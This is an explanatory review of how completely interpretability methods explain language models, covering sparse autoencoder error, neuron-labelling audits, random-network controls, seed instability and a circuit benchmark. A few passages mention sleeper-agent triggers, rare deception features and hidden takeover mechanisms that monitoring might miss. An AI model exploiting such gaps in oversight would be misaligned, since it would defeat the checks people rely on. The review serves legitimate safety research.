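Bricken and colleagues described a stricter test. Researchers would write an explanation of each feature, have a language model predict the feature's activations from the explanation alone, and insert those predictions into the network. The remaining loss would reflect what the explanations left out. They estimated that simulating 100,000 features for one 4,096-token text would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices.

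Counting the parts of a network that have a plausible label is relatively easy, but labels are often too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier automatic scoring method gave a high score to an explanation that covered every use of "stop". The method mostly rewarded explanations for including the cases where the feature is active, and barely penalised false alarms.

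The opposite problem is a feature that misses many instances of its supposed concept. For *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, Anthropic's interpretability team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the company's language models, rate how relevant four concepts were to 160,000 snippets of text. The team took the concepts from features it had already labelled. The labels did not describe the features perfectly, and some evidence suggested that several features together represent one broad topic. A label can therefore be correct nearly every time a feature is active and still give a poor idea of where the model represents the concept.

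It is also uncertain how many features there are to label. Gao and colleagues cite an Anthropic dictionary with 34 million entries, only 12 million of which were active in a test on 10 million tokens. Features also split as dictionaries grow. In a dictionary with 512 entries, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 entries, they found three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. The number of labelled features tripled, though the third revealed a distinction the team had not expected. The share of individual neurons with a readable meaning, which became disputed in 2026, is another count of this kind.

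Counting explained behaviours is closest to what a safety team needs, because the team may want to know which of a model's actions researchers can explain. But there is no standard list of behaviours to count. For example, researchers can report the share of prompts for which attribution graphs gave them some insight, but that share depends on which prompts they try and what they accept as insight.

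### Features too rare to find

Chris Olah introduced the comparison with dark matter in the same Anthropic notes. His team had extracted 13 million features from Claude. Some represented neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections, which none of the features represented. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places. If the rest of Claude's knowledge is similarly detailed, Claude has at least 1.3 billion features, 100 times as many as the team had found. He thought most features might be too rare to detect without a major improvement in method.

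Some evidence supports the idea that rarity is the obstacle. Earlier work at Anthropic found that whether a dictionary has a feature for a particular chemical element, city, animal or food depends predictably on how often it occurs in text. The assumption that every place Claude can identify has its own feature is weaker, because the model might instead represent a particular coffee shop by combining features for cafés, a street and a neighbourhood. Olah offered the argument as a hint, and researchers cannot check the total by counting because it would include features they cannot find.

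If these features exist, losing any one of them barely changes an average measure. Suppose a network uses a feature for one token in a million, and losing it raises the loss on that token by 5. The average loss rises by 0.000005, too little to notice. Losing a hundred thousand such features would together raise it by 0.5, so the rare features could still account for much of the lost performance.

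For safety, a single rare feature may matter more than average reconstruction accuracy. A dictionary could reconstruct a model's activations on ordinary text almost perfectly and still have no feature for a trigger like the one in the sleeper agents experiment.

### Errors that bigger dictionaries leave behind

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used "dark matter" for something they could measure directly: the error that remains when an autoencoder's reconstruction is subtracted from the real activations. They studied several hundred published autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, open language models from Google and Meta with between two and nine billion weights. For each autoencoder they looked for a fixed matrix B that could predict the error from the activations:

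x − x̂ ≈ Bx

They fitted B to 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. B accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder, and for about half in typical cases. The size of the error was easier to predict, with a linear formula explaining 70% to 95% of its variance.

The success of B suggests that autoencoders consistently fail to learn some parts of activation space. For example, if an autoencoder always returned certain directions at half their proper strength, a fixed matrix could restore the missing half. Engels and colleagues checked whether B was only correcting a general tendency to make reconstructions too small, and found that it was not. But B does not explain the missing part, because its input is the complete activations, including everything the autoencoder missed. The error may still be as hard to interpret as before, even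 though it is linearly predictable.

They called the part that B could not restore "nonlinear error". As a share of the original variance, it is roughly the FVU multiplied by the share of the error that B fails to predict. For example, a small dictionary with an FVU of 20%, half of it predictable, and a larger one with an FVU of 15%, a third of it predictable, both have a nonlinear error of 10%. These numbers are invented, but the team found this pattern in the middle layers of both Gemma models. At a fixed number of active features, the total error shrank as dictionaries grew, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant over several orders of magnitude in dictionary size. In other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat, though there were fewer autoencoders to compare.

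The large dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as the small ones. This makes it less likely that scale alone will remove the remainder, at least with this kind of autoencoder. The team's projection to still larger dictionaries assumes that the trends continue.

The nonlinear part of the error also affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. They also trained new autoencoders on each part separately. The autoencoder trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for linear error, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small, but they fit the team's view that nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features of the usual kind.

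Two attempts to reduce the error had limited success. A better procedure for choosing which dictionary entries to use reduced the total fraction of variance unexplained by 3–5% but left nonlinear error almost unchanged. Reconstructions from earlier parts of the network predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error, which suggests that some of it reflects computation that a dictionary for a single location cannot capture.

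Claflin proposes that the part an autoencoder misses reflects how features combine. For example, "surprise" with "birthday" suggests joy, while "surprise" with "diagnosis" suggests anxiety, and a plain sum of features cannot represent that difference. He added a component that predicts the autoencoder's error from its features, including products of pairs. It reduced the error by 23.4%, but 95.5% of the correction came from the linear terms and only 4.5% from the products, which represent interactions between features.

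Training the autoencoder and this component together reduced the error by 41.3%, from 0.275 to 0.162. But Claflin's first autoencoder had an error of 0.136. If these figures are on the same scale, the combined model was worse than the best plain autoencoder in the paper, and the 41.3% reduction reflects a weak baseline.

It is also unclear how much damage these errors do. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that an autoencoder's error disturbs a model's predictions more than a random error of the same size, and Claflin measured a threefold difference. That would mean the part the autoencoder misses is unusually important. But Engels and colleagues cite two follow-up studies in which the effect disappeared when researchers replaced the random error with a shift along the difference between two real activations. A model may be insensitive to changes that never occur in practice, which would make random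 errors look misleadingly mild.

### What a dictionary of activations cannot contain

Even a perfect reconstruction of a network's activations would not fully explain the network, because activations are the results of a computation, not its steps. Attention is the clearest example. A dictionary may show that "Paris" arrived at the last position of a sentence, but not why an attention head copied from the position of "Paris" rather than from another. Inspecting the heads directly is also difficult. Sharkey and colleagues report that individual heads are polysemantic too, and that their attention patterns can often mislead people who interpret them.

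Representations may also extend over several layers, and Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence of this in language models. A separate dictionary for each layer would then list fragments of one representation as unrelated features, or list the same feature repeatedly. High scores at every layer would not show that these entries are connected.

Another difficulty is that some features need more than one dimension. In earlier work, Engels and other colleagues found circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama, including one for the days of the week. A dictionary can approximate the days-of-the-week circle with seven directions, one for each day, and explain most of its variance. But the list of directions does not show that the days come in a repeating order, or what a point between Tuesday and Wednesday would mean.

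Olah argued in the 2024 notes that this is less serious than it looks, as long as features still add up and grow stronger according to the rules of linear representation. A circle can follow both rules, in which case it behaves like an endless collection of ordinary features and most existing methods need little change. If representations break the rules, he wrote, "it's back to the drawing board", because researchers would have to reconsider even what the weights between features mean. Other researchers have found "onion-like" representations that do not fit in any linear subspace, though only in recurrent networks (an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time) trained on artificial tasks.

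### The claim that we understand less than 5%

Researchers are often said to understand less than 5% of the computation in the most advanced models. An early example of this claim is in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a page from January 2026 or earlier on an online AI safety wiki. The page gives the figure three times without a source or method. A search for the wording found only this wiki and no primary measurement, though an older source may exist.

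Other numbers from the wiki look unreliable. The same page lists nearly 34 million interpretable features found by Anthropic in Claude 3 Sonnet, and elsewhere lists 10,000 to 100,000. The first number appears to be the size of the dictionary that Gao and colleagues mention, most of whose entries were inactive. A companion page on interpretability coverage puts coverage of a full model at less than 1%, with confidence rated as high.

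The larger problem is that "5% of computation" has no defined unit. If it means loss recovered, the 98.2% for GPT-4 contradicts it, at least for one layer. If it means the share of features found, Olah's rough argument gives 1% or less for Claude. If it means the share of a model's behaviour that someone could predict from its mechanisms, the figure might well be below 5%, but nobody has the list of behaviours needed to calculate it. "Less than 5%" is best read as an informal judgement that most of the work remains. The newsletter Hyperdimensional made much the same judgement without a number in October 2026, calling mechanistic interpretability "very far from being solved".

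## The 2026 claim that most individual neurons can be read

Researchers turned to dictionaries because most individual neurons seemed unreadable. Neurons would otherwise be a convenient unit of analysis, since their activations are the network's own values and leave no reconstruction error. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, argues that the field gave up on neurons too early. He published the essay on 15 October as an informal working hypothesis and revised it on 30 October. Cammarata had helped establish the view he now rejects, having co-written *Zoom In* and started the OpenAI project that produced one of the most discouraging figures about neurons.

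### How GPT-4 labelled GPT-2's neurons

That project was *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. The procedure had three steps:

1. GPT-4 read excerpts of text that strongly activated a neuron, with the activation marked at each token, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
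2. GPT-4 then received only the explanation and some text, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token.
3. The team scored the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The explanation captured more than half of the variance (a correlation above about 0.7) for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7% of the total. Cammarata now describes this as the share that was interpretable by the project's "most generous measure".

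The criterion was still demanding. Suppose a neuron is active on one token in ten, and an explanation predicts those activations exactly but also predicts equally strong ones on an equal number of tokens where the neuron is silent. The correlation is 0.67 and the explanation captures 44% of the variance, so the neuron counts as uninterpretable. A neuron could also fail because GPT-4 missed the pattern, described it badly or simulated it badly. But this kind of scoring was lenient about overly broad labels, such as the one that covered every use of "stop". The 1.7% therefore depends on the explainer, the simulator and the choice of text as well as on the neurons.

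Bricken and colleagues also got a similarly poor result in 2023. In the one-layer model they studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

### The cat-and-car neuron again

Cammarata's best-known example is the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V shapes, which appear in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and foxes, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and reports that Cammarata noticed the pattern in about five seconds,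 after thousands of hours studying the model.

The pool table and the bullet train are good evidence that the neuron detects V shapes, because nobody who thought of it as a cat-and-car detector would have predicted them. But the images that researchers generated to excite the neuron included whiskers, which would not help excite a pure V detector. The revision of 30 October partly addresses this by clarifying that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that they share a V shape. This version fits both sets of observations, but it is weaker than the claim that the neuron simply detects Vs.

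Cammarata's other reinterpretation, of the car feature that spreads over dog neurons, matters more for the theory because this feature is the standard example of superposition in a real network. If the network stored "car" in that combination of dog neurons, some later neuron should recover the car from it. Cammarata says that none does, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of this kind. If he is right, the field has lost its main example from a real network and has only toy models left.

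Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer, but he judges 99–100% of those in the new version easily interpretable. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, a smaller network should combine more unrelated things in each neuron because it has less room. Cammarata instead found broader concepts in the smaller networks, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network has separate neurons for many kinds. This tests the two explanations against each other, though it concerns image models and relies on his own judgement of what is interpretable.

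### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to a motif he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron begins to respond to things related to what it already detects, then to things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that the network had combined a letter pair with an unrelated phrase.

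The idea goes back to a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, which Cammarata co-wrote in 2021, before he had watched neurons change during training. To test it, he retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the hardest-to-read neurons he could find. They too had spread to reasonably related features.

Another case shows that a neuron can respond to inputs that only seem unrelated. *I Can See Everything*, a review of the essay in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron in a frontier language model. The neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to base64-encoded web addresses and some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But the decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and the Bengali, once translated, was also connected to "pr".

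The "pr" neuron has a short description that someone could check on new text. The "iy" neuron is harder to summarise, because someone who knew only that it detects "iy" would not predict "do it yourself". The history explains why the two belong together, but anyone using the neuron to predict behaviour needs the whole list. Cammarata partly accepts this, and suggests treating such a neuron as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. That is easier to study than an arbitrary mixture, since each known meaning is a clue to the others. Some of the difficulty with circuits that Olah and colleagues described in 2020 remains, because two neurons with three meanings each still leave nine possible relations for the weight between them.

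### What the audits counted

Cammarata applied these ideas to language models, including GPT-2 XL. He used modern AI tools to help examine a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now thinks that about 70% have just one main meaning.

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

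A pole is one end of a neuron's range, either its positive or its negative activations. GPT-2 XL's neurons hardly go below zero, but many newer models calculate each activation by multiplying two numbers:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If the gate is 2, SiLU gives about 1.76. Multiplying this by an "up" value of 3 gives an activation of about 5.3, and multiplying it by −3 gives about −5.3. The neuron is strongly active in both cases but has opposite effects on later layers, so it makes sense to study the two poles separately.

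This choice changes what 90% means. A neuron can have two clean poles that respond to unrelated things, such as ships for the positive pole and tax law for the negative pole. If 90% of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, both would be clean in 81% of neurons.

| Study | Model | What it assessed | What counted as success | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues (2023) | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | A short explanation captures over half the variance | GPT-4, by a fixed procedure | 1.7% |
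| Hindustan Times on Cammarata's sample | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | Cammarata with AI tools | About 70% |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, often with related offshoots | Goodfire, in preliminary audits | About 90% |

The rise from 1.7% to 90% is therefore not a fifty-fold improvement in any single measure. The two results for GPT-2 XL give the most informative comparison, because its neurons did not change between 2023 and 2026. The difference must come from better tools, a looser criterion or both. Repeating the 2023 scoring procedure with explanations from a current model would help separate these causes.

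Sampling error is the smallest problem with this estimate. For 70% of 500 neurons, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 4 percentage points, which gives a range of 66% to 74%. This range accounts only for chance in which neurons were sampled. If the judge is too generous, a larger sample will narrow the range without correcting that error.

Cammarata acknowledges that the result depends heavily on the activation threshold. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so whether it has one job or several depends on how weak an activation is counted. His tool also wrongly marked some of the Titanic neuron's activations as unrelated because it looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. In small samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations,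 he puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer 97%. He considers a single score unimportant, but restored the number to the essay because early reviewers felt lost without one.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, gives the looseness of the criterion as one of his main objections. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata answers that the reason meanings share a neuron matters more than how many there are. That reply is fair if the question is whether networks pack concepts arbitrarily, but the number of meanings also affects whether a person can read a neuron's label and know what it will do.

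Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher, objected that the essay contained no rigorous evaluation. Cammarata had called the language-model audits preliminary and promised a technical paper.

### Goodfire's technical paper

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, appeared on 10 November 2026. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many groups of neurons. Because this is a different model, the paper does not directly check the 90% figure for Qwen3-32B.

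They first tested how many activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's experts to zero for each token. The loss rose by 2.9%, which they call modest. On the illustrative scale from the previous section, that would be like training with 56% or 75% of the compute, depending on the exponent. So on any one token, most of the experts' contribution comes from a small fraction of the neurons, but the rest contribute something. The team's descriptions mainly cover the strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of each neuron's range.

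They then classified neurons mainly by what they do in the network, and only secondarily by the similarity of the texts that activate them. For a given activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used it, then grouped similar traces into "modes". One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Most neurons had a single mode or one far more important than the others. This partly answers Nanda's objection, since the groups depend on the computation and not on what a reader finds similar. But the claim in the summary covers only a majority of neurons, and Tigges and colleagues concede that some are genuinely polysemantic.

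The most useful part of the paper tests plain-language descriptions of neurons. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it, and other models tried to use the descriptions in three ways.

Given a neuron's description and a passage, a judge model was 95% accurate at predicting whether the neuron would be active, when the inactive passages were random text. This contrast is easy enough that a vague label can pass. The label "Colorado" will distinguish a passage about Denver from a recipe, but so will "American places". The judge's positive predictions can also be much less reliable in use than on a balanced test, because active passages may be rare. If a neuron is strongly active in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, only about 2% of the passages it flags will be ones where the neuron is strongly active.

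The second test resembles the one from 2023. A model used the description to simulate the neuron's activations token by token, and the team substituted these values for the real ones. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the damage caused by removing the neuron, relative to the most the test could have restored. The score depends on how the network uses the activation, so a label that only sounds right is less likely to score well. The score also leaves out weak activations, which the 2023 correlation included, so 73% can't be compared with 1.7% either.

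Finally, a model used the descriptions to write new text, some of which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A seriously wrong description would be very unlikely to produce such text. However, the test favours the neuron's main mode. For example, someone could write a passage about Colorado that strongly activates the neuron without knowing that it also responds to tornadoes.

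Together, these tests go well beyond the essay's audits and largely answer Potts's objection. But they come from the same company, and from a team that includes the essay's author.

### Evidence from outside Goodfire

Some support predates the essay. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, so explaining a computation with neurons need not involve more parts than explaining it with those features. The researchers used this finding to build a method that traces circuits directly through neurons. Sparse autoencoders had seemed necessary partly because circuits made of neurons looked too spread out to trace, so the result weakens the case for using autoencoders, even if many neurons remain hard to label.

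*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, followed on 23 November. It examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a prompt about password-cracking software and for one about the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John" both times, for the program John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author, although it would look clearly polysemantic if judged only by its inputs. An automated description of when the neuron is active did not mention John.

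They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Because this is a share of cases rather than of neurons, a neuron could still add one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another. Inputs also still matter, because a safety team that wanted to know whether a model was thinking about hacking would learn little from knowing that a neuron promotes "John".

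Shone and Dunlap also addressed two other reasons for avoiding neurons. One was that the meaning of a neuron's output might change from layer to layer. When they moved neurons' outputs to different layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of them. The other was that networks seem to spread facts over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but found that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Their work is the closest thing so far to independent support, but it does not replicate Goodfire's audits because it uses a different model and a different definition of what a neuron does.

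### What happens when someone pushes one neuron

Other researchers have tested neurons by changing them one at a time. For the *Neuron Persona Library*, a public database, they pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons up and then down while asking the model "Who are you?" The model normally introduces itself as Qwen. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, when they pushed up one neuron in layer 7, the model said it was a smallpox virus.

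The method adds the neuron's output direction to the residual stream, initially at 1.25 times the stream's typical size. If the reply is incoherent, it tries smaller additions. The neuron may never have an effect nearly this large in normal use. The result shows that the direction can change the model's answer, but not that the neuron's function is to represent smallpox. Equally large additions in random directions might also produce strange personas, so the count alone does not show that neurons are better units than other directions.

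The database's makers list further limits. They used a single question, and Claude Haiku 5.5 assigned all the labels without human checks. When they reran 580 clear personas under three different processing arrangements, 536 reappeared.

*It's not you, it's your AI*, a post in the newsletter Klement on Investing, reports a more targeted experiment in which Park and colleagues (2026) found a single neuron that influenced investment advice in each of several open models, including Qwen3, Llama 4 and Gemma 4. By changing its activation, they could switch the recommendation for a stock or a whole portfolio. Such a neuron might represent something about investment, but it might equally represent optimism, or agreement with whatever the prompt suggests. Finding out requires evidence about when the neuron is active and which parts of the model normally use its output.

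### From readable neurons to readable behaviour

Even if every neuron had a good label, researchers would still have to explain how neurons work together. For example, the labels "wheels" and "windows" explain little about the car neuron without the AND that combines them. HeadTopics attributes this objection to Nanda, while SingularityHub attributes it to Jacob Hilton, an AI safety researcher.

Hindustan Times reports a related worry from Nanda that researchers might understand part of what a neuron does but find it hard to guarantee that they have the complete picture. In a deliberately absurd example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could, in combination with one that represents socks, be part of a plan to take over the world. The audits assess neurons one at a time, mostly by their most common uses, so they could miss a dangerous mechanism that uses familiar neurons in a rare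 combination.

Small labelling errors also accumulate, so a high score for individual neurons can coexist with poor explanations of behaviour. Suppose a behaviour depends on 20 neurons, and each label is right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 labels are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. To be 90% sure of all 20, each label would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. The 90% accuracy assumed for each label is different from the share of poles with one main job, and a single wrong label will not always spoil an explanation.

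Cammarata replies that the errors are not independent. He compares interpretability to a crossword, in which every solved entry constrains those around it. If someone labels a neuron "Colorado" but its strongest inputs come from neurons for storms, the mismatch reveals a wrong label or a missing meaning. He also argues that bigger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. On this view, understanding the whole network may be easier than locating one broad concept such as deception, which probably consists of many smaller parts. He calls his final step, that this might be most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative.

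*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a pseudonymous post published by inneratom-ai on 28 November, tests part of this optimism about scale. It applies the sparsity test from Goodfire's technical paper to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, measuring the share of neurons that must stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needs about twenty times as many active per token.

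The post measures only how many neurons a model needs, not what they mean, so it leaves open whether neurons in the larger models are easier to read. But its results make the accumulation of errors more serious. inneratom-ai notes that Goodfire's own test kept 320 neurons active in each layer for every token. If 320 labels are each right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is about 4%. Few explanations would need every one of those neurons, but the crossword effect would still have to remove many errors before readable neurons gave a reliable account of what a large model does.

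## Tests against known answers, random networks and repeat runs

A readable label is good evidence about a network only if the method that produced it gives worse labels when there is nothing to find. Researchers can test a method by applying it to an untrained network, running it twice and comparing the results, or trying it on a network whose mechanism they already know.

### Networks that have learned nothing

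A transformer with random weights has no learned concepts, so its features should be hard to explain. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. (The first version of their paper had the blunter title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.) They trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of each model:

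- the ordinary trained model
- the same model with every weight replaced by a random number, matching the average and spread of each trained matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) left in place
- the model as it was before training began
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise instead of each token's embedding, so that the same word looked different every time

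They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion weights write an explanation of each feature. The same model read passages with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. The score is the chance that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing scores 0.5.

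In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Reconstruction error and the share of variance explained were also often similar. Loss recovered was not a useful comparison, because a random network predicts text very badly with or without an autoencoder. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower, as in Bricken and colleagues' work, where scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. The label scores therefore became less useful for telling trained models from random ones as the models grew.

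Entropy, used here to measure how many different tokens activate a feature, did separate trained from random networks. If p is each token's share of the feature's total activation, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p. A feature active only on "river" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activation is divided equally among eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise. Their features mostly detected one or a few tokens, so they were easy to describe correctly and scored highly. High entropy does not show that features are good either, since the noise control also had high entropy.

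Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why random networks have features that can be labelled. The first is that the text already contains sparse structure and random layers preserve it. If a token's activations x are a mixture of a few underlying features z, so that x = Dz, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The features are the same but point in new directions, and an autoencoder can still find them. The second explanation is that random networks create or strengthen sparse-looking structure. When the team passed word vectors through a small random network, autoencoders needed fewer active features to reconstruct the outputs than to reconstruct the inputs, and the same happened with pure noise. The experiments gave some support to both explanations but did not determine which matters more.

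Heap and colleagues say explicitly that these results do not mean autoencoders find only trivial features in trained models. They cite work on chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that language differs because its rare words already correspond to meanings, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. But a high average score for labels alone cannot show that a language model has learned the labelled concepts. The score must be compared with that of a random network, and the same applies to labels for neurons.

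### The same method run twice

If a dictionary lists the features a network uses, a second dictionary trained on the same activations should list them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 entries and were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

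An algorithm paired the entries of the two dictionaries one to one so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. An autoencoder has two directions for each feature, one for detecting it and one for writing it back into the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both directions led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. That threshold, an angle of about 46°, is loose by everyday standards, but two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of only about 0.04.

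By this count, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, dictionaries with 131,000 entries shared 30%. The share of features found in only one dictionary fell slowly as more dictionaries were trained. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the others.

At least one of the unshared features was easy for people to understand. It was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in the second autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague description about characters embedded in longer words, so anyone who trained only that autoencoder would have missed the feature.

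Longer training increased the overlap between runs, while larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced it. An older type of autoencoder was more stable, and earlier studies of GPT-2 that used this type with smaller dictionaries had found over 90% overlap. According to Paulo and Belrose, runs differ because the training problem has many good solutions and the starting weights determine which one a run reaches. Even so, the lower overlap between larger dictionaries is awkward for the search for a complete inventory, because larger dictionaries should come closer to one.

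Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 entries, on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared across runs. The average was about 75%, higher than in the earlier study, but the model, the layer's location and the matching rule all differed. Most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none.

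The team compared removing random sets of stable features with removing sets of unstable ones four times as large, to allow for unstable features being active less often. Removing the unstable features changed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions only modestly, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. Unstable features also tended to detect superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic explanations, against 11.3% for stable features.

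Even the unstable features, taken together, occupied largely the same part of activation space in every run, and that part was smaller than the one the stable features occupied. A flat surface can be described with many different pairs of axes, and autoencoders seem to do something similar with this region. That would explain why the individual directions change between runs while the region they cover stays largely the same.

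These results support Paulo and Belrose's own practical response to the instability, that a dictionary can be a "pragmatically useful decomposition" without being the only correct list of features. A researcher who wants to find or monitor legal citations needs a good feature for them, even if another run would have divided the space differently. Researchers can also select for stability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and built a new dictionary from the most reproducible ones. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary.

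The reply fails when someone needs to show that a feature is absent. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope of listing all of a model's features to check, for instance, that it will never lie. If the feature for a rare kind of deception appears in only some runs, its absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Finding a feature in repeated runs also doesn't show that the model learned it, because two autoencoders trained on the same random network might well agree on its single-token features.

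### Networks with a known mechanism

A more direct test is to apply a method to a network whose mechanism is known and check whether the method finds that mechanism. Researchers can build such a network by writing a short program and using a compiler, such as Tracr, to translate it into a transformer's weights. Compiled weights can look quite unlike trained ones, so the networks in a benchmark called InterpBench are instead trained in a way that forces them to keep a specified circuit.

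*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), combines one network of the second kind with four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. Its tasks are completing a sentence with the right name, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Competitors submit results to public leaderboards, which score them on hidden test examples.

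The first track, circuit localisation, asks which connections in the model matter for a task. Researchers keep a proposed circuit, patch in activations from a contrasting input everywhere else, and measure how strongly the model still favours the right answer:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty)

Here m is the right answer's lead over the alternative. If the lead is 5 for the full model, −3 with everything patched and 3 for the circuit, the faithfulness is (3 + 3) / (5 + 3), or 75%. The benchmark repeats this for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the connections and averages how far the faithfulness is from 100%, giving more weight to wider ranges of circuit size. This average is called the circuit-model distance, and 0 is the best score. A companion score rewards only connections that help the model reach the right answer.

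When the circuit is known, the benchmark can instead check whether a method gives higher scores to the true connections than to the others. Guessing should score about 0.5. The results below are for the name task, which uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to".

| Method for ranking connections | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
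|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patch each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Gradient estimate, patching in averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
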